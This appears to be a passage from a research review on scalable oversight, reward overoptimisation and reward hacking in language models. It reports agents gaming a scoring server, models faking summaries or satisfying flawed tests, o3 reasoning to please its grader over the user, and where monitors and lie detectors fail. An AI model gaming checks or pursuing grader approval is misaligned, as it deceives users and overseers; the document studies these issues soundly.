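Here $s_{\text{supervisor}}$ is the supervisor's accuracy, and the other two terms are the student's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels and on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the student scores 75% with the supervisor's labels and 90% with correct ones, PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

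Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small differences | Falls |
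| Predicting preferences for ChatGPT's answers | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

The language tasks covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers improved results on these tasks by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest supervisor trained the largest student. For reward models, further training on the conversation text, without the preference labels, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

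Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Students of every size still agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned some of its mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 15 points to PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, ordinary training would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

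*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Its bounds on the student's error depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and on how closely training fits the student to the supervisor's labels. A student can beat its supervisor only on questions where the two disagree, so a student trained to agree on every question can't do better than its supervisor.

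Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may be too optimistic. Larger models may find small models' errors hard to imitate, whereas a model trained on human writing may predict human errors very well, such as a preference for longer or more flattering answers, which is probably easy to learn. The pretraining text also contained examples of people doing many of these tasks correctly, but it would contain none for work beyond human ability. Finally, the researchers measured only how accurately reward models predicted preferences. They did not train a policy against those reward models, and doing so would have favoured answers that exploit the remaining errors.

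By 2026, AI agents had found much better methods for small models. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which has the same first author as the 2024 experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

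One of the agents' methods estimates how reliable the weak label is for each question, combines the label with the strong model's own prediction, and retrains the strong model on the result. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system with the method that estimates label reliability, results improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences too crudely by asking only for a one-token choice between two answers.

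The agents also had a score that someone supervising superhuman work would lack. A server compared their predictions with correct labels and returned the PGR whenever they asked. Even so, some agents gamed the test. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and used that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether programs were correct, but it ran them and reported the results. The researchers still understood the agents' work, so they were able to catch and disqualify these entries.

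### Stronger AI graders and shared errors

A developer can also replace the weak grader with a stronger model. This helps if the stronger model detects errors that people miss, but it helps less if that model makes the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose one grader misses 10% of wrong answers. If a second grader also misses 10%, and its errors are independent of the first's, only 1% of wrong answers get past both. If the second grader instead misses 80% of the wrong answers that the first missed, 8% get past both.

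Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{a_{\text{observed}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{1 - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

A simplified version of the measure counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two models that are each correct on 90% of questions would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. If they match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

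Among 130 open models from early 2025 or before, those with higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in base models. Similarly, in the results for legal questions described earlier, models that erred usually chose the same wrong option.

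Goel and colleagues also had nine models, without access to the correct answers, judge free-form answers from 39 models. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, including models from other developers, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to avoid this bias.

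Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Across 12 pairs of weak supervisors and strong students, students improved more on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's. Some of the improvement came from questions the supervisor got right but the student got wrong even when trained on correct labels. If capable models continue to become more alike, there will be less of this complementary knowledge to pass on. These findings are correlational because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to others without also changing its ability.

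Newer graders still miss many errors. Naboulsi describes a 2026 audit in which Ren and colleagues examined models that reach the right answer to a science or mathematics problem by an invalid shortcut, such as trying every possibility. The share of such solutions rose from 2.2% on the easiest problems to 37.4% on the hardest, though weaker models took more shortcuts than stronger ones. A panel of three judging models missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed, and a grader that compares only final answers would have missed all of them.

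### How oversight changes with the difference in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success depends on its ability relative to the model it oversees. They used four games in which one model tries to deceive another, and rated players with the Elo system from chess. In this system, the overseer's probability of winning is

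$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{opponent}}-E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

where each $E$ is a player's rating in its role. Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. The researchers then fitted how each role's rating changed with a model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena. Their estimates for an opponent with a general rating 400 points higher are as follows.

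| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work much better than the rest, but a judge would score 50% by guessing. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Success generally fell further as the difference in ability grew.

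In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, raising the ability of both players favoured the overseer, who gained more from general ability than the opponent did. In Backdoor Code it favoured the opponent, because stronger models more often planted a flaw that worked, although they were no better at hiding a working flaw. Oversight could therefore keep up in some kinds of work if developers improve graders along with the models they grade, but a fixed grader, such as a person with three minutes to check the work, would fall behind.

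These numbers are extrapolations from simple games, and the researchers told the opponents to deceive. A model in ordinary training may not be trying to deceive, so the estimates are more informative about resistance to sabotage than about everyday grading errors.

### Using a lie detector to decide what experts check

Experts who cannot check everything can check the answers most likely to be deceptive. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested this approach at the research organisation FAR.AI. Their detector was a simple classifier trained to distinguish truthful from deceptive answers by the activity in the model's middle layer. Answers that the detector flagged went to an expensive, reliable labeller, and the rest went to a cheap one that a plausible lie could fool. They used the resulting comparisons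 to train a reward model and then a policy in the usual way.

This method worked better with larger models. They represent honest and deceptive answers more distinctly, which makes deception easier to detect. That outweighed the risk that a larger reward model can learn more precisely which lies the cheap labeller accepts, and that a larger policy can exploit them better. At the strictest setting, where the detector caught 99% of deceptive answers in the training data, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed the same trend, though less clearly at looser settings.

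Even 14% is far more than the 1% of deceptive answers that the detector missed in the training data. Training probably shifted the models towards the kinds of lies the detector misses, and shifted larger models less.

Detectors flag more honest answers by mistake when their training data does not match the task. The researchers measured this by setting detectors to catch 90% of deceptive answers and counting how many honest ones they also flagged.

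| Detector's training data | Honest Llama 70B answers flagged | Honest Qwen 32B answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

Out of 100,000 honest answers, the detector would wrongly send 300 to the experts in the best case and 67,000 in the worst. When it had learned from other models' text instead of the policy's own answers, strict settings led it to flag more than half of the honest answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. A cheaper version of the method rejects flagged answers without consulting an expert. It worked almost as well when false alarms were rare, but when they were frequent it would punish the model for honest answers.

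The test was also easier than detecting lies in work that nobody can check, because every lie in the dataset was identifiable from the conversation and another model could have found it by reading. For work that nobody can check, developers would have no reliable labels for training a detector and would have to rely on the kind of transfer that caused the false alarms. In the 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been nearly perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the models that had gone through RLHF, it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that those models did not represent their wrong answers as wrong. A lie detector can only find answers that the model represents as false, so it would miss honest mistakes that the evaluator also misses.

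## Does stronger optimisation drive the reward and the intention apart?

When training optimises a policy against a fixed, imperfect reward, the results developers want tend to improve at first, then level off or get worse while the reward keeps rising. Using a larger reward model or training it on more comparisons delays this divergence. Larger policies sometimes exploit a flawed reward less, because their extra ability makes it easier to do the task as intended, and sometimes more, because it makes new exploits possible.

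A learned reward that is slightly wrong about some answers is enough to cause this, even if the raters are unbiased and able to judge the answers.

### Why selection favours errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens in training because training selects for answers with a high proxy reward. An answer's proxy reward is its true value plus the grader's error, so an answer can score highly because it is good or because the grader overrates it. The highest-scoring answers tend to be both good and overrated.

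Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. If the true value $v$ and the error $e$ are independent, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, then answers with proxy reward $s$ have an average true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where Var stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 are worth 1 on average, and answers that score 6 are worth 3. The shortfall grows from 1 to 3, but the true value grows as well. Errors of this kind waste part of the optimisation without making it harmful.

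Optimisation does harm only if the reward model's errors are worse among unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, even when the extra length is only padding.

Suppose that before reinforcement learning, 49% of a model's answers are poor and worth 0, 50% are good and worth 1, and 1% are padded and worth −1. The reward model scores poor and good answers correctly but gives padded ones a 2, so it is right about 99% of answers. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then gives these results:

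| KL penalty | Padded answers | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| $\beta=1$ | 4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 12% | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 52% | 1.51 | −0.04 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 75% | 1.75 | −0.50 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, but strong optimisation replaces good answers with padded ones, and developers cannot detect this change from the proxy reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect by writing the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious feature. In one case it presents, RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive in training.

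### Measuring the downturn

Measuring this effect in language models requires knowing the true value of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of people. They called it the "gold" reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Because they could compute the gold reward at every stage, they could see when it stopped rising.

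The experiments used reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ does not change the policy's parameters, but the distribution of its chosen answers differs from the policy's own by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

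$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit, and these $\beta$s are unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gold reward of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$, with a gold reward of $\beta d$.

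The table works out some peaks for illustrative constants, with $\alpha$ equal to 1 throughout.

| Method | $\beta$ | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 106 | 3.09 |

The best-of-$n$ peaks occur when choosing among about 1,400 and 180,000 answers. In reinforcement learning, cutting $\beta$ by a quarter lets the policy reach more than five times the KL divergence before the gold reward falls. With $\beta$ at 0.40, continuing training to a KL divergence of 148 would erase the entire gain in gold reward.

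Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward achieved at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Fresh feedback should help more. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model $k$ times during optimisation, the curve implies that the gold reward rises by an extra $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$. In the illustrative case with $\beta$ at 0.40, covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

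### Larger reward models and larger policies

In reinforcement learning, a larger reward model gave a later and higher peak, because $\beta$ fell smoothly as reward models grew while $\alpha$ stayed nearly the same. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in $\beta$ as greater robustness to answers unlike those in the training data.

The size of the policy had much less effect. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one started with better answers and so gained less from optimisation. But both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues caution that these models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model strategically.

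Methods that skip the separate reward model show a similar downturn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests one way size helps. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

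More comparisons also raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold reward that each could deliver. In a simplified mathematical model, they also proved that the gain cannot exceed

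$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence that developers allow, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

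Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much feedback roughly doubles the useful KL divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. The measured peaks followed this $\sqrt{\log M}$ pattern closely, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted clearly worse.

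The proof assumes that the starting policy has no information about which answers are good, and that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. Neither assumption holds for a large base model, which may have learned a lot about people's preferences during pretraining. The formula's limit therefore applies to learning from comparisons alone, and not to a model that can combine them with what it already learned.

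In these experiments the gold labels are correct by definition, so the results don't account for mistakes in people's feedback. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

Size is a poor predictor of robustness when comparing reward models from different families. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair contains a sound answer and one of similar length with a specific flaw, such as fake authority, a missing reasoning step, or the removal of necessary caveats. Lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers to the many questions about law and compliance. Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

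| Reward model | Parameters | Sound answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% |

The larger InternLM2 model scored ten points higher than the smaller one, but lower than two much smaller models from another developer. It was also worse than the smaller InternLM2 model at rejecting fake or unsupported authority, scoring 83.8% to the smaller model's 89.9%. When Liu and colleagues edited the final layer of each reward model to make it less sensitive to particular flaws, accuracy on those flaws rose by 21.1 points on average, with no change in model size.

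A language model wrote most of the flawed legal answers on request. Answers that a policy found by optimising against these reward models would probably be harder to reject.

### Exploits that only capable agents find

In some tasks, how far the reward and the intention diverge depends heavily on the policy's own ability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents, which were not language models, in four simulations: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward and increased the agents' size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In four of those five, the fall was abrupt because larger agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

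In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents merged their cars into the traffic. Larger ones stopped them on the ramp, so that the cars already on the highway did not have to slow down. For example, suppose that 20 cars average 27 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops on the ramp instead, its passengers never arrive, but the other 19 cars can drive at 30, which raises the average across all 20 to 28.5.

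Tests on smaller models give little warning of such an abrupt change, because the trend in the true reward can look healthy until an agent becomes able to carry out the exploit. In some of Pan and colleagues' tests, training agents for longer or giving them finer control or better information also lowered the true reward, as adding parameters did.

Making agents larger did no harm with the other four rewards. In one version of Riverraid, for example, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and counted the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that kept their plane motionless at the start of the level. In another version, the reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. Larger agents did no worse, but longer training eventually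 lowered the true reward.

Gao and colleagues' larger policy did not exploit its reward any sooner, whereas many of Pan and colleagues' larger agents did. A plausible reason is that a small language model can already write a long or overconfident answer, so making it larger adds little to its ability to fool a reward model. Pan and colleagues' small traffic agents, however, apparently could not find or carry out the manoeuvre that exploited their reward. If so, coding agents may resemble the traffic agents more than they resemble chatbots, since tampering with a test suite takes skill.

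### What the theorems rule out

A reward that is safe under any amount of optimisation would have to be almost perfect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Their example is a robot whose owner values cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It never ranks a worse choice above a better one, though it sometimes ranks them equally.

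This safe case disappears once policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, leaving aside rewards that treat all policies as equal. One version of the argument starts with two rewards that never conflict, so some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Both rewards can be rescaled so that the best policy gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Another policy might then have a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.4. Tossing a coin between the best and worst policies gives an average of 0.5 on both scales. The proxy ranks the other policy above the coin toss and the true reward ranks it below, so the proxy is hackable.

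Language models choose their answers at random, so the theorem is relevant to them, but it shows only that a harmful change exists, and training might never find it. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they show that some unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of distinct policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test, which counts optimisation as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than under the starting policy. By this test, training with $\beta$ at 0.25 is reward hacking in the example with padded answers, but training with $\beta$ at 0.5 is not.

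Staying close to the starting policy does not always prevent this either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that one answer in a trillion has an error of a million points. A policy that produces such answers once in 100,000 attempts gains about 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 from the starting policy. Its other answers need not improve. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero while doing no better than the starting policy on the true objective.

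By contrast, if large errors are exponentially rare and independent of true value, and there is no upper limit on how good an answer can be, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly appeared to fit this safer case. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger model. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.03 points of reward at most, despite a KL divergence of about 13.

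They doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. Gao and colleagues' curves support that doubt, because the gold reward would not have fallen if the errors had been both light-tailed and independent. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for passing all tests, rules out the heavy-tailed case but not ordinary exploits, since a hard-coded answer can earn the full 1.

### Errors that do no harm

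Whether an error matters depends on whether training ever moves the policy towards the answers it affects. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for policy gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. In their simplest case, the score that determines an answer's probability grows at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

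where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. An answer with a below-average reward loses ground. Overrating it slightly is therefore usually harmless, as long as its reward stays below the average. An error about a very improbable answer is also harmless at first, because the small $\pi(y)$ keeps its growth slow. But the longer training runs, the rarer an answer must be for their guarantee to hold, so stronger optimisation can turn a harmless error into a harmful one.

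Some errors in the reward even help. Suppose that the best answer is worth 1 and starts with a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and starts at 10%, and all others are worth −1. At the start, training reinforces the mediocre answer 89 times as strongly as the best one. The policy can then settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A faulty reward that scores the mediocre answer at −1 prevents this.

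Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for following either could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both led it to learn both. But partial reward worked well when the instructions were about equally difficult.

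A reward model's accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of the results of training with it. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the simulated truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement by that simulated standard stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when the accuracy measure ignored errors that were probably harmless. RewardHackBench also measures accuracy on fixed pairs, so its scores should be interpreted cautiously.

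This is consistent with the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured, but it means that the theorem on hackable proxies overstates the danger of a typical error under limited training.

### Larger models under better and worse rewards

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied model size and reward quality in the same experiment. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones.

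The crudest reward scored only the form of the outcome and strongly favoured refusal, so a model could score well by refusing harmless questions. A better reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for evidence from the image. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which outputs showed reward hacking.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
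| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answers | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference answers and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Under the outcome-only reward, the hacking rate more than halved between 2 and 8 billion parameters, but fell by less than one percentage point from 8 to 32 billion. A 4-billion-parameter model with reference answers hacked less than a 32-billion-parameter model without them. The largest model with reference answers had the lowest rate.

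Training could make a model's outputs worse even when its rate of hacking was low. Under the outcome-only reward, the judge rated 54.9% of outputs from the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, as worse than those from before reinforcement learning. Its average quality fell by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale, less than the 0.98-point drop for the smallest model. When the reward used reference answers, only 26.4% of the largest model's outputs got worse, and its average quality rose by 0.22 points.

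The keyword check for image evidence made hacking worse at every model size, apparently because models could satisfy it by naming objects without using the image. On a separate chart task, the researchers had the 235-billion-parameter model check the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a check helps only if it is reliable. This comparison is weak because the tasks differ and the same model supplied the training signal for the chart task and judged its results.

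The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In an extreme test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. Hacking fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion with the DAPO algorithm, but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO.

All these rates rely on a judge from the same family as the models it judged. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, so this one may have been more lenient with the larger Qwen models, which would exaggerate the benefit of size. This bias is less likely to explain the differences between rewards, because those comparisons have the same models on both sides. But a judge can also miss faults that are more common under one reward than another, and the study did not check the judge's verdicts with large-scale human grading.

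### Training models to reason

Reinforcement learning can increase reward hacking without a change in model size. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and the scoring program checks only that every summary exists and has the right format. A model that invents the missing summary gets full marks. In another, one test for a coding problem expects a wrong answer.

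The researchers compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of hacking rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These increases are relative, so a 170% rise means the rate became 2.7 times as high.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT | OLMo-3-32B-Think |

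The OLMo pair showed the smallest rise, and its earlier model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The later training stage also included preference training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole rise.

On average, hacking rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. All four developers had used verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, so the increase was largest in the kind of work the models had been trained on. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

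Longer reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. The two Claude models hacked at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it. Extra reasoning seems to help some models notice an exploit and others reconsider using one.

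The increase after training is therefore hard to attribute to longer reasoning alone. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the hacking came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

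## Does reinforcement learning teach models to pursue the grader's approval?

Reinforcement learning taught a model to pursue its grader's approval, to some extent, in at least one large training run. During reinforcement learning, the behaviour of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came to depend more on what the model believed its grader rewarded, even when it also believed that users or developers wanted something else. An attempt to reproduce this in an open model found no effect. Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether models that learn to cheat in training go on to misbehave more widely.

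A model may learn any of several rules that earn the same reward in training, a problem known as underspecification. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned as much reward as looking for the coin, and the agent learned to run right.

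The rule an agent learns seems to depend partly on what stands out in its environment. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents behaved there.

A language model could learn the rule of doing whatever the grader rewards. Suppose a coding model can solve all of 100 problems, but the tests for five of them accept only a wrong answer. If the model always writes what the user wants, it passes 95. If it correctly works out what the tests accept and writes that, it passes all 100. Both approaches earn the same reward on the 95 sound problems, and the second earns more on the other five, so nothing in this training favours the behaviour that the developers want.

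Developers could retrain the coin agent on levels with the coin in other places. A similar fix may not work for reward-seeking, because every new training task also has a grader whose approval the model can pursue.

Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is hacking its reward, though it may never consider what the grader will approve. A reward-seeking model with a good grader may behave perfectly. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and say it can vary with the task, so a model might follow its users in conversation and its grader when it writes code. Their definition covers models that value approval for its own sake or want it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

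### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Some models write about their graders in their reasoning. Researchers asked a copy of o3 saved late in training for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But written reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it, and its actions often don't match what it wrote.

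Telling a model in its prompt what the grader prefers is also unreliable. In one case where the grader and the user preferred different code styles, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs through further training, a method described in their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, on what the grader supposedly prefers, and about as many on what another party prefers. One pair of collections describes OpenAI's automatic code grader as giving higher marks for list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users as preferring ordinary loops. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents and a second copy on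 documents that reverse the two preferences. None of the documents describe a model acting on what it knows, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and compute

$$\text{Grader gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader prefers } f) - P(f \mid \text{other party prefers } f)$$

where $f$ is a feature of the code, such as list comprehensions, and in each copy the party not named prefers the alternative. If a model uses list comprehensions in 70% of programs when it believes the grader wants them, and in 20% when it believes users do, the gap is 50 points. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that sides with users.

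The second party is necessary because models infer what one party wants from what another wants. In early experiments with a single party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leaders must want them too, and began using them.

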